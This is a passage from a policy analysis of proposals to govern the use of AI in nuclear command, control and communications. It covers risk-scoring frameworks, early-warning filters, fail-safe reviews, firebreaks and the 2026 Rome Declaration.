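Saltini suggested developing the framework into a scoring system to identify high-risk models, but gave no weights or formula. The results would depend heavily on both. In a hypothetical example, assessors score technological risk from 1 to 5, the area of use from 1 to 4, and autonomy from 1 to 3, with higher numbers meaning more risk. They examine an LLM that suggests courses of action to a leader and a semi-autonomous vision model that analyses sensor data.

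| | Technology | Area | Autonomy | Scores added | Scores multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM suggesting courses of action | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 15 |
| Vision model analysing sensor data | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 16 |

The LLM ranks as the riskier system if the scores are added, but the vision model does if they are multiplied. If states banned every system with a sum of 9 or more, they would exclude the LLM and allow the vision model. If they instead banned every system with a product of 16 or more, they would do the reverse.

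The ranking also depends on how the scores are spaced. If the assessors think each level of impact is twice as serious as the one below, they would score the four areas 1, 2, 4 and 8. The LLM's product then rises to 20 (5 × 4 × 1), while the vision model's remains 16, so the LLM is now riskier under multiplication too.

These reversals occur because the scores are only rankings. Safety analysts face the same problem in failure mode and effects analysis, where they multiply scores for a failure's severity, probability and detectability. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* explains that a score of 4 is higher than a score of 2, but not necessarily twice as high, so the product has no clear meaning. Adding the scores has a similar flaw, because it treats one step up in autonomy as equal to one step up in impact.

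Risk matrices, which combine ratings for frequency and severity into a level of priority, are widely used, but Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little rigorous research on whether they improve decisions. Although Saltini's framework has more dimensions, it would also need evidence that it improves decisions.

The definitions could be as much of a problem as the arithmetic. The example gives the LLM the lowest autonomy score because it performs a single task, drafting options. But the LLM also fits the definition of a semi-autonomous system, because a leader must still make the crucial decision. With an autonomy score of 2, it would total 10 by addition and 30 by multiplication, both well above the vision model's totals. The low score would also be misleading if leaders under pressure tended to accept whatever the LLM suggested.

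Better testing would give assessors a stronger basis for scoring reliability. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends measuring how often a model makes things up under a wide range of realistic conditions, using data from the setting where the military would deploy it, some of which may be highly sensitive. It also recommends tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulated attacks on the model and the people using it. The tests could not establish how many points of reliability should offset one level of impact, which is a judgement about how much risk to accept.

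States could avoid part of the problem by comparing systems without calculating a total. If one system scores at least as high as another on every measure, and higher on at least one, any formula in which each score adds to the risk will rank the first system as more dangerous. An LLM that suggests courses of action is riskier in this sense than the same LLM sorting maintenance records. States could also set rules for particular combinations, such as a ban on opaque models in all high-impact areas. Such a ban would be close to the November moratorium, which pauses certain models in certain areas. It would also exclude the LLM in the example without any arithmetic.

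A rule like this would still not account for independent checks, and neither does the 2023 framework. A missile detector whose alarms count only if a separate radar confirms them would get the same grade as one with no such check. Saltini corrected this in the 2025 brief, which includes redundancy among the factors an assessor must consider.

### Reporting, shared testing and human control

The November report contains several proposals that states could adopt without a moratorium. Saltini recommended that the five states use national reports, for example to Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings, to describe how they plan to manage AI risks. She also suggested "fear mapping", in which governments would report their worries about each other's use of AI in nuclear systems, and a UN body might design and collate the reports. Fear mapping would cost little and require no agreement on definitions.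 It could reveal that two governments fear different things, though a government might also use its report mainly to accuse its rivals.

The most ambitious of these proposals is a shared laboratory where states would use standard methods to red-team their AI applications together. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The United States and China seem very unlikely to bring a real warning system to such a laboratory, because the results would show an adversary how to defeat it. They might more plausibly share methods, or practise on a commercial model that neither uses in NC3.

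For models below the high-risk level, Saltini recommended a joint commitment to keep a human in the loop in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Officials would discuss human control and the danger of relying too much on automation, while non-governmental experts worked out how to ensure oversight in practice and test AI systems for nuclear use. This approach makes sense if the moratorium has already removed the most dangerous models. Without the moratorium, the pledge would also have to cover those models, and by 2024 Saltini no longer thought a pledge of human control could do that on its own.

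### From a pause to risk thresholds

The shift to thresholds is clearest in the December 2024 article by Saltini and Pan. They object to prescriptive commitments, which specify what a state must or must not do, such as "the exclusion of certain types of frontier AI systems". They argue that these commitments create a false sense of security because they do not adapt as technology changes and cannot guarantee that the risk of accidents stays below a given level. This criticism applies to the 2023 moratorium, though they do not mention it.

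Their alternative comes from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators at first mainly prescribed safety features, without calculating how likely each sequence of failures was. A 1975 study of reactor safety introduced such calculations, and regulators researched them further after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark that the average frequency of a large radioactive release from a reactor accident should be below 1 in 1,000,000 per year of operation. The commission illustrates this type of rule with skydiving. Such a rule would require a parachute to open above 5,000 feet and let the skydiver choose between a rip-cord and an automatic device.

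Applied to NC3, this approach would let each state choose its own technology as long as the whole arrangement was safe enough. Saltini and Pan pair their suggested limit on accidental launches, 1 in 10 million a year, with a general goal that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use. The two can conflict. Suppose the existing system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accidental launch each year, and a new one with AI would reduce this to 1 in 100,000. The new system would meet the general goal but exceed the limit by a factor of 100. Rejecting it would leave the more dangerous system in place, unless the state also had to fix or replace that one. Saltini and Pan want the limit to apply to the whole configuration, with or without AI, so their proposal would require changes to existing systems that exceed it, as well as caution about new software.

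The comparison with reactors is weakest on data, because reactor operators can record how often pumps and valves fail, but no one has comparable records of how an AI model behaves during a nuclear attack. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. But in either case states would have no usable threshold, and a prescriptive rule might be the best remaining option. Nuclear regulators kept some prescriptive requirements, along with several layers of safety systems, because they could not quantify every risk.

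In the 2025 brief, Saltini keeps the idea of a threshold but does not propose a figure. An assessor would consider the model's technological attributes, its role in NC3 or adjacent systems, and the level of human control and redundancy. Including adjacent systems significantly extends the 2023 framework, which graded only uses within NC3. The thresholds rest on the principle that no AI failure may lead to miscalculation or increase the risk of a catastrophe.

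Taken literally, that principle is as hard to satisfy as the demand to solve every technological risk, because no engineer can promise that a failure will never contribute to a disaster. It is more workable as a design rule that no failure of an AI system should be enough to cause a catastrophe by itself. Engineers can check a design against this rule by assuming the AI gives the worst possible output and asking what would prevent that output from causing a catastrophe.

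Whether thresholds would be weaker than a moratorium depends on what happens to systems that nobody can assess. A moratorium would exclude them, but the brief does not specify whether thresholds would. If they were excluded, thresholds would work much like a moratorium, except that individual systems could be admitted if they passed an assessment. If states could use unassessed systems until someone demonstrated the danger, thresholds would offer much less protection. The rule for these systems would decide many of the most important cases because, by Saltini's account, engineers cannot yet reliably predict how advanced models will behave in unfamiliar situations.

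Saltini does not explain why the brief no longer proposes a moratorium, but its EU audience may be part of the reason. The EU has no nuclear weapons, and France is its only nuclear-armed member, so the EU cannot declare a pause itself. It can fund research and bring governments together, and Saltini asks it to do both. The research would identify how AI could lead to nuclear escalation, sort applications by risk, and give the five nuclear-weapon states a basis for agreeing on thresholds. She also expects technical progress to remove some current limitations and create new ones, which is a reason not to base a rule on the faults of today's models.

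Gryazin's July 2026 commentary for the European Leadership Network does not revive the moratorium either. He thought a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems deserved serious consideration, but wanted states to begin with measures they could adopt sooner, such as notifying each other of exercises that involve autonomous systems. The phrase comes from a declaration that Nobel laureates and other participants adopted in Rome that month. Negotiators of such a treaty would have to decide which uses of AI are reckless, and would need something like Saltini's thresholds to do so.

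## The case for careful use of AI in nuclear support systems

Some specialists would let armed forces use AI in nuclear support roles now, as long as people keep control of any launch. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, argue that well-designed systems could lower the risk of nuclear war by improving early warning and helping a country's forces survive a first strike. A paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) goes further, arguing that the United States must integrate AI as it modernises NC3, while ensuring meaningful human control.

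The argument rests on a comparison between a warning system that includes AI and the one officers have now, which also fails. It can therefore hold even if AI makes errors.

### Human error and machine error

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts the assumption behind many warnings about nuclear AI that armed forces will use it recklessly, for instance by automating early warning completely. Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues that militaries want their systems to work, test them strictly and dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons. People are unreliable too, since they make fatal mistakes in war when they are tired, angry or badly trained. These incentives are only partly reassuring, because the same militaries also wanted their warning systems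 to work in 1979 and 1983, when those systems gave false alarms.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) argues that an AI combining the sensor data would almost certainly have reported an attack during the American false alarm of November 1979, even though the incident seems to support the point about human error. The alarm came from an exercise tape, and a realistic tape supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would produce. Someone had to look beyond those data to recognise the mistake.

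AI might be better at checking the equipment than at judging the attack. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests using it to find odd patterns in sensor readings that point to a broken or unreliable instrument. This could help with faults like the worn-out computer chips behind other American alarms. It would not have exposed the exercise tape, because the tape's data were realistic. Comparing those data with live radar and satellite data would have exposed it, but conventional software can do that.

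### More data than analysts can handle

Warning systems collect more satellite, radar and intelligence data every year, and Agahi expects analysts to struggle to review it all during a crisis. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green had already raised this concern in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), and thought that automated processing could help operators identify both real threats and false cues.

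Software can help rule out objects that aren't missiles. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a machine-learning program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Another method, which Agahi takes from a Nuclear Threat Initiative paper, compares the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles.

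The invented warning system from earlier shows what such a filter might achieve. Without the filter, the system raises one false alarm every ten years and detects 99% of real attacks, and only about 1% of its alarms are real. If an AI filter removed nine in ten false alarms but also one in fifty real ones, false alarms would occur once a century and about 9% of alarms would be real. However, the system would miss 3% of real attacks instead of 1%.

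Whether that is a good trade depends on the country's forces. A country whose missile submarines would survive an attack can still retaliate after a missed warning, but one that keeps all its missiles in known silos might prefer to accept false alarms. Designers could also have the filter mark doubtful alarms instead of removing them, though the result would then depend on how officers treated the marked alarms.

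In the Chatham House article on AI and nuclear weapons, Marion Messmer favours using AI in early warning but warns that peacetime data differ from crisis data. A filter that removes nine in ten false alarms in an ordinary year might do much worse when both sides are moving their forces.

### Time to think

Messmer and Horowitz hope that faster analysis would give leaders longer to decide. Faster missiles leave less time between launch and impact, and recognizing a launch quickly could recover some of that time. Leaders under less pressure might reason more carefully and be less tempted to strike first on a false warning.

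AI would probably save little time after a launch. It cannot make a missile visible before its engine heats up, so it can only shorten the interval between the first signal and a report that officers trust. Intelligence from before a launch could provide much more time, perhaps days, but is much more ambiguous. Depp and Scharre give the example of an algorithm that detects missiles being fuelled. An analyst who sees the label "fueling" may look for more information, but the label "preparing to launch" implies a conclusion that the pictures may not justify.

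Giving leaders more time does not by itself justify a system, as the Soviet Perimeter system shows. If its sensors indicated a nuclear attack and senior commanders then stayed silent for a set period, Perimeter would reportedly pass launch authority to a relatively junior officer. Its designers wanted to guarantee retaliation even if the leaders died, so that leaders would not have to make a hasty decision. Depp and Scharre reject such "dead hand" systems because an accident could lead to nuclear war, and they want the United States to promise never to build one.

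### Role and backup

Lin describes AI as "just another way of programming a computer", potentially useful wherever nuclear forces use computers. An officer who accepts a word processor's suggested ending for a sentence is already using AI, and nobody objects. Lin considers it absurd to let AI decide on a launch. For uses between these extremes, he lists six conditions that make a use less risky, which the table applies to three examples. Most of the table's answers are illustrative, though Lin does cite predictive maintenance as a low-stakes use and recommended courses of action as hard to evaluate.

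| Condition that lowers risk | Predicting when a part will fail | Detecting missiles, with a separate radar check | Recommending a response in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | Yes | No | No |
| Companies do something similar | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Very little | Very little |
| Facts can show whether the output was right | Yes | Partly, in test launches | No |
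| The rest of the system works without the AI | Yes | Yes | Only if staff still prepare their own options |
| Something can limit the damage from a failure | Yes | Yes, the radar | Only if someone rejects the advice |

Under Lin's standard, a use of AI makes more sense the more conditions it meets. He does not combine the conditions into a score because they measure different things, but counting them is a simple form of scoring that gives each one equal weight. A use with catastrophic stakes could still meet the other five conditions, so governments might want to treat the first condition as a requirement.

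The type of model is not one of the conditions, but it affects some of them. For example, it is easier to establish whether a classifier was right than whether an LLM gave good advice. Lin also thinks a country's wider nuclear posture matters. A country that gave up its silo-based missiles would have less need to launch on warning, so a false alarm would be less dangerous, whatever software raised it.

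One possible backup for an AI system is a second AI system. The United States already has a rule of confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor, and Depp and Scharre ask whether it should also require two AI systems with different algorithms and training data. This would protect against a fault in one system or an attack on it, but less well against a wrong assumption in both sets of training simulations.

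Depp and Scharre do not consider a person in the loop a sufficient backup. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft, partly because they did not fully understand their highly automated equipment. Depp and Scharre want designers to give people an active part in the analysis, because someone who watches a machine for hours is unlikely to step in correctly when it fails.

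### The cost of waiting

A ban or a long delay also has risks if the technology works. Horowitz describes three stages in people's attitudes to a new technology. At first they expect too much of it, which encourages automation bias. Disappointment then produces a trust gap, in which they distrust it even though it has improved. With experience, their expectations come to match what it can do. Horowitz's example of the trust gap is the American Civil War, when Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating ones that were already mature. In early warning, a trust gap could mean that officers fail to recognise a false alarm that better software would have exposed.

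On this account, a pause would be most useful early on and have greater drawbacks later. A government would need to know which stage it was in, but Horowitz offers no test for that. He suggests that slightly distrusting an effective missile-warning algorithm might help protect against automation bias.

Horowitz's third stage may also be hard to reach in nuclear warning, where officers see too few alarms to learn from. Exercises could help, but they show only how the software handles situations planners thought of.

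The case for careful use also depends on the government being careful. Horowitz expects countries that are confident they could retaliate after a first strike to take fewer risks with AI. More vulnerable countries, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, might find automation more tempting. The argument is therefore strongest for the United States, the country most of its supporters have in mind.

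### What each author would allow

Lieutenant General John "Jack" Shanahan, a retired US Air Force officer, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In his *Arms Control Today* article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control: It's Even More Complicated Than You Think* (2025), he is much more cautious than Depp and Scharre. He expects AI to be valuable in designing warheads and keeping them safe and secure. But he considers current LLMs "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" to analyse intelligence for nuclear decisions, and doubts whether AI agents, which act with little supervision, will ever be safe in or around NC3.

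| | Accepts or favours | Rules out or distrusts |
|---|---|---|
| Depp and Scharre | Early warning and detection, with safeguards | Dead-hand systems; nuclear weapons on drones that can return to base |
| Messmer | Early warning and surveillance if they give leaders more time; treaty verification | AI in launch decisions |
| Lin | Predictive maintenance, planning before a conflict, control of access to weapons | AI in launch decisions; sees high risk in judging intent and recommending action |
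| Horowitz | Early warning, if the algorithms prove effective | Automatic triggers for nuclear use |
| Shanahan | Warhead design, weapon safety and security | AI in launch decisions; LLMs in nuclear intelligence analysis |
| Agahi | Combining data, filtering false alarms, checking sensors | AI as a replacement for human judgement |

Depp and Scharre object to nuclear-armed drones because a government could send one on patrol without having decided to strike, whereas launching a missile is itself a decision to strike. During the patrol, the government would depend on the drone's software and radio link, and the United States has lost control of drones before.

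These arguments are relevant to the ELN papers but were not written in response to them, so the ELN's strongest opponents have not really tested its case. Depp and Scharre's 2024 article and Messmer's article do not mention the ELN. Horowitz and Shanahan cite none of its papers, although Shanahan cites Depp and Scharre. Lin lists several proposals for international agreements on AI, but not Saltini's moratorium. Agahi draws on SIPRI and the Nuclear Threat Initiative for the dangers and benefits of AI. Direct discussion of Saltini's work is rare. VCDNP's *Artificial Intelligence and NC3* describes one example, the March 2024 event on her report, but the ELN co-hosted it.

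### US Strategic Command's aims

US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, is more enthusiastic than most of these authors. In a 2024 speech, its then commander, General Anthony Cotton, said the command was "exploring all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to help modernise NC3. Breaking Defense reported his view that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture".

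In March 2025 Cotton told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Shanahan quotes this as a model of a clear public commitment to human control, but also thinks that greatly accelerating nuclear decisions would probably do more harm than good. Cotton's statement does not specify which decisions AI would accelerate. His position is compatible with Shanahan's if AI speeds up the staff work and leaves the president longer to think, but not if the whole process gets faster.

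Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has named warning, decision-support tools and war gaming as uses for AI, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*. Correll said AI would not replace people in key decisions. He also expressed the kind of belief that worries Saltini, predicting "a profound, possibly existential advantage" for the first nation to make full and responsible use of AI in areas including sensing, planning and command.

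### Adoption in 2026

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (June 2026) returned to their earlier article and reported that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's work on AI. The Pentagon had made some progress, for example in NC3 cybersecurity, but was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

In the same month, Daniel Boguslaw wrote in The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* that AI is "now coming to the nuclear arsenal", citing government documents, contracts and statements by commanders. Boguslaw's main concern is "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or pre-emptive strikes to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off. AI would help to predict a launch and choose targets.

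The two accounts describe largely different things. Software that finds another country's missile launchers can count as intelligence analysis, which Scharre and Depp list as a priority, without being part of NC3. It could still add to the pressure to launch on warning that Saltini describes.

There is little public evidence of modern AI inside NC3 itself. Lin wrote in 2025 that nobody outside government knew how any particular country used AI for any particular task in nuclear command and control. Later that year Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3, though he thought its use in neighbouring systems was almost certain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) says automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades. These accounts differ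 partly because "AI" can include the rule-based software of the Cold War. But Shanahan's claim about intentions is hard to reconcile with Cotton's 2024 speech.

The public record on American systems contains more plans than confirmed uses:

| Activity | Evidence | Relation to NC3 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis and planning in the 2026 war with Iran | Use, reported by Scharre and Depp and by Agahi | Outside |
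| AI for NC3 cybersecurity | Progress, reported by Scharre and Depp without details | Inside |
| Northrop Grumman's program to reduce false missile tracks | In development in 2024 | Missile warning |
| Defense Innovation Unit technology to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data | Plans, announced in September 2026 | Missile warning and intelligence |
| Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence | Stated aim of senior officers | Adjacent |

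The reference to Golden Dome comes from Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. In 2022, the Pentagon published a wider strategy for linking its sensors and commanders across all the services. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), AI would be central to interpreting incoming data under this strategy, and one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3. The strategy is evidence of what the Pentagon intends, and Correll said that in deploying new technologies the United States is "not where we need to be yet".

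LLMs may affect nuclear planning sooner through tools that military staff already use. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, has nearly two million users, according to GovCIO Media & Research. An analyst could use such a tool to summarise a conventional conflict, and the summary could later reach nuclear planners with no sign of how it was written. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would be far easier to introduce than a ban, and leaders would know which statements to check against the original reports.

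### The remaining disagreement with Saltini

Much of the case for careful use is compatible with Saltini's later papers. Her 2023 framework rates maintenance monitoring and training as low-impact, and in her 2025 brief she accepts that cautious integration could help with intelligence collection and situational awareness. The European Leadership Network's *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* is even closer to the careful-use position. It recommends a joint pledge on human involvement, practical norms for safe use and better training for operators. Only the broad moratorium in Saltini's July 2023 commentary clearly conflicts with what Messmer, Depp and Scharre want for early warning.

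The dispute is mainly about early warning and advice in a crisis. On early warning, Saltini and the advocates of careful use agree on more than their conclusions suggest. She accepts that a vision model might help as one of several sources, and Depp and Scharre want systems to meet the reliability standards of nuclear operations. But Saltini wants engineers to largely deal with hallucination and cyberattack first, while Depp and Scharre expect clearer Pentagon guidance to speed up adoption. Neither side has proposed an error rate for deciding whether a particular system is ready.

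Supporters of careful use disagree about AI advice in a crisis. Lin and Shanahan take positions close to Saltini's, while Depp and Scharre leave open whether an official may bring the president an algorithm's recommendation to launch a nuclear attack. A pause only on LLMs that recommend responses in a nuclear crisis would therefore block almost nothing these supporters have asked for, though it might deprive US Strategic Command of some of the decision-support tools it wants.

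## The case for safeguards that reach beyond a pause or a human-control pledge

Several analysts who share Saltini's worries doubt that a pause on AI in NC3, or a promise to keep people in control of launches, would remove much of the danger. They are also concerned about software outside NC3. For example, a president might act on an intelligence summary written by an LLM even if no nuclear command system used AI.

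Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, told an audience in Washington that the most consequential risks may come from AI speeding up decisions and shaping what commanders believe to be true, rather than from giving AI authority over weapons. He distinguishes nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority over nuclear forces, from NC3, by which he means the hardware and software that make this possible. He concedes that the distinction used to seem pedantic, especially to officials from countries that organise these decisions differently. It matters more now because AI can affect the people who hold authority without touching the equipment.

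In written testimony in March 2026, Admiral Correll described AI and machine learning, which help US Strategic Command interpret large streams of data, as "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes this as evidence that nuclear forces are adopting AI faster than governments are regulating it. Correll's words do not show that any of this software is inside NC3. If it is outside, a rule confined to NC3 might miss it.

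### Fail-safe reviews that cover AI

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent check on how well a country's nuclear and related systems resist accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use, which governments are supposed to repeat periodically. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), senior director Isabelle Williams calls for every country with nuclear weapons to undergo a new generation of reviews that take account of AI.

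Williams argues that AI is already entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. It could therefore influence how leaders interpret a warning or judge an enemy's intentions, even if AI plays no part in a launch. Williams also finds it unclear what human control means when leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or when events move too fast for leaders to keep up without AI.

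A review can follow information across the boundaries of NC3. Reviewers might imagine a crisis and trace everything the president would hear about it back to its source. Suppose they find that two intelligence agencies use the same commercial model to interpret satellite pictures, although the president's advisers treat their reports as independent. If the model mistakes an exercise for launch preparations, both will report launch preparations. A ban on AI in NC3 would not apply to either agency. The reviewers could recommend that one agency use a different method, or that analysts look at the original pictures whenever the two reports agree on something alarming.

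As the earlier example of two sensors showed, agreement between sources is much weaker evidence of an attack when their errors can share a cause. Allowing for this requires knowing what the sources have in common.

Reviewers could also find weaknesses unrelated to a government's own use of AI. A ban on AI in NC3 would not stop an adversary from using AI to look for flaws in older NC3 software. It also would not have prevented the false alarm of November 1979, when data from an exercise tape reached live warning screens. A reviewer who had asked how that could happen might have found the problem beforehand.

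Williams identifies one important limit of the method. Past reviews assumed that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. AI may undermine all three assumptions. If engineers cannot test a model adequately, a more thorough review will not allow the team to certify it as safe. The team can still examine what would happen after the model made a mistake, including who would notice and how soon.

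Finding the right reviewers would also be difficult. Williams says that most developers of frontier models know too little about nuclear operations, and that many of the officers and officials responsible for nuclear weapons know too little about advanced AI. A useful team would need people from both groups, all with security clearances. It would also need to repeat its review often, because a supplier can replace a model several times between reviews that are years apart. One solution would be to require a new review at fixed intervals and after any major change to a model or its role.

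A review does not remove a dangerous system either unless the government acts on the findings. The government will probably keep most of them secret, so its citizens and rivals will not easily know whether it has acted.

### Firebreaks

The ELN and its partners in the Firebreaks project, the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, also regard the human-in-the-loop principle as necessary but insufficient to prevent every kind of accident that AI could cause. The ELN cites the American version, which Congress affirmed in 2024 and which requires "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A president who ordered a launch because of a false AI-generated assessment could still meet this requirement, since people would carry out every step of the order.

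The partners think researchers have described the dangers at length but offered only "tentative and scattershot" recommendations. They plan to work in three stages:

1. Specialists in AI policy and nuclear operations draw up a menu of specific measures.
2. The partners use tabletop exercises and other feedback to assess whether the measures are adequate and appropriate for the United States.
3. Experts on other nuclear-armed states consider whether the measures would work there.

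Finding those experts is the ELN's main task, and it will be hardest for Russia, where working with the ELN can lead to prosecution. The project builds on the ELN's earlier work, including a report on emerging technologies that recommended fail-safe reviews.

The tabletop exercises could reveal that officers would find a measure unworkable, but they cannot show that a measure is sufficient. In 2025, Shanahan called exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient" because no simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

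The project's page promises a menu of options but does not yet list any. The best public indication of what it might contain comes from Kimball, the executive director of the Arms Control Association, who credits the project's coordinator, Xiaodon Liang, with some of the research behind his July 2026 speech in Italy. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to build automatic "tripwires" or "firebreaks" into their command systems, which would block any step towards nuclear use or escalation that a person had not approved. He gives two more specific examples:

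- AI that assists early warning should have no physical connection to launch authority.
- Nobody should use AI-assisted software to choose targets for nuclear war plans, or to choose new targets once a nuclear war has begun.

The physical separation is the easier of the two to implement because engineers can inspect or remove a cable. It would reliably prevent a warning program from launching a missile on its own, but it would not have changed the outcome of Saltini's Taipei scenario, in which the AI only reported an attack and a human leader ordered the response.

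The limit on targeting software goes further because it removes AI from part of the advice a leader receives. It would also be harder to define. Planners could comply by choosing every target themselves and still rely on an AI-made map of the enemy's missile launchers that largely determines their choices.

An automatic block has a related weakness. Software can easily recognise a launch order that lacks human approval, but has more difficulty recognising an "escalatory" step in a conventional war, such as an attack on a radar that the enemy also uses to watch for nuclear missiles. The designers would have to list those steps in advance, and a person under pressure might approve one without realising what it meant.

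Kimball also wants governments to give a standing group of experts regular reports on their use of AI in nuclear command and the safeguards they have adopted. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) also proposes independent audits. Reports and audits could reveal faults that no tripwire would detect, but military staffs will be reluctant to describe their weak points to foreign officials.

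The Arms Control Association returned to the subject in the November 2026 issue of its journal, *Arms Control Today*, which carried Shanahan's September remarks and a feature by Darryl Scarborough. In *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), Scarborough argues that human launch authority will be meaningful only if states use cooperative agreements to turn the principle into working safeguards. Shanahan likewise called the 2024 agreement on human control between Presidents Biden and Xi a starting point, and hoped that a coming meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi would begin to turn it into concrete measures.

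### Testing and function creep

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) gives the most detailed list of measures for a single government. It draws on a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. The federation held the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, which also funded the work. The federation offers the measures for discussion and does not attribute them to any participant.

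The participants sorted the possible uses of AI into eight areas, from weapons research and maintenance to advice for the president. They thought research might carry relatively little risk, while decision support could carry extreme risk. They also objected to being "pro-AI" or "anti-AI" in general, since parts of NC3 already use some form of AI. The federation advises specifying the function, the system and the human role before judging the risk, which is close to Saltini's framework without the scores.

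The resulting options fall under five headings:

| Option | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Limits on nuclear decisions | No launch authority for AI; narrow roles for decision-support tools; clear records of who is accountable |
| Testing | Separate tests for each use, including false alarms, deliberate manipulation and changes in performance over time |
| Lower-risk uses | Begin with maintenance, logistics, finding software flaws and sorting imagery; new approval before a tool takes on a more sensitive role |
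| Sharing information | Incident reports, technical briefings and joint red-teaming by government and industry |
| International norms | Shared terms and testing practices, and voluntary limits, instead of waiting for one comprehensive institution |

The testing proposals respond to what several participants called the "spiky" performance of current models. A model may do very well at one task and unexpectedly badly at a similar one, so good results in an office, or even in conventional operations, do not show that it is fit for nuclear use. The federation wants testers to assess people and software together under realistic conditions. A model that is right 95% of the time may be safer than one that is right 99% of the time if officers can recognise the first model's mistakes but not the second's. The federation expects nuclear uses to need much higher reliability than ordinary software but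 does not propose a figure.

"Function creep" is the gradual spread of a tool from a harmless role to a dangerous one. The federation would prevent it with administrative firebreaks, which would bar officials from moving a tool to a more sensitive function without new review, testing and authorisation. Kimball's firebreaks, by contrast, are technical blocks inside a command system.

Imagery tools show why such a rule might be necessary. The federation considers imagery triage, in which software decides which pictures an analyst should see first, a suitable early use. An agency might start with a program that prioritizes pictures of missile bases, then add a label for unusual activity, and later one for probable launch preparations. Saltini rates identifying launch preparations as a high-impact use. No single upgrade would look like a decision to put AI into nuclear warning, and a one-time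 ban on high-risk systems might never apply to the program because it entered service as a low-risk one.

The rule depends on somebody noticing that the function has changed. That is easy when an agency buys a new module, but much harder when analysts start asking an existing chatbot different questions. Officials would have to monitor how people use a general-purpose model as well as record why the agency bought it.

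In a paper written for the same meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggests that the United States will have to expand its Personnel Reliability Program, which vets people who work with nuclear weapons, as AI spreads into nuclear command. One reason he gives is that there are public reports of people behaving differently after long interaction with AI systems. Neither a limit on software nor a pledge of human control deals with that possibility, since the pledge is based on the assumption that the human is reliable.

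### The Rome Declaration

Participants in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War took a much more demanding position in July 2026. More than 200 people, including staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, attended the meeting at the Vatican, according to *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026). *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reported that over a dozen Nobel laureates signed the resulting declaration in Rome on 16 July. The signatories included former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and the Congolese doctor Denis Mukwege, according to *Humanity at the Threshold* (The Elders, 2026).

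The signatories joined limits on AI to nuclear disarmament. The main demands in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) are:

- a treaty against "the reckless integration of artificial intelligence" into the systems that command, control and launch nuclear weapons
- "fail-safe reviews to reduce the vulnerability of their nuclear forces" to unauthorised control or manipulation by AI
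- national policies that "lower alert levels; extend decision time" and move away from launching on warning
- negotiations, on an agreed timetable, towards "the verifiable and irreversible elimination of nuclear weapons"
- a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development", with shared means of verification

They also wrote that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch.

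Their fail-safe reviews are narrower than the ones Williams proposes. They concern AI used to attack or manipulate nuclear forces, whereas Williams would also examine accidental errors by AI that a government has chosen to use. The treaty might cover some of those errors, but only within command, control and launch systems, so an intelligence tool outside them could still mislead a president.

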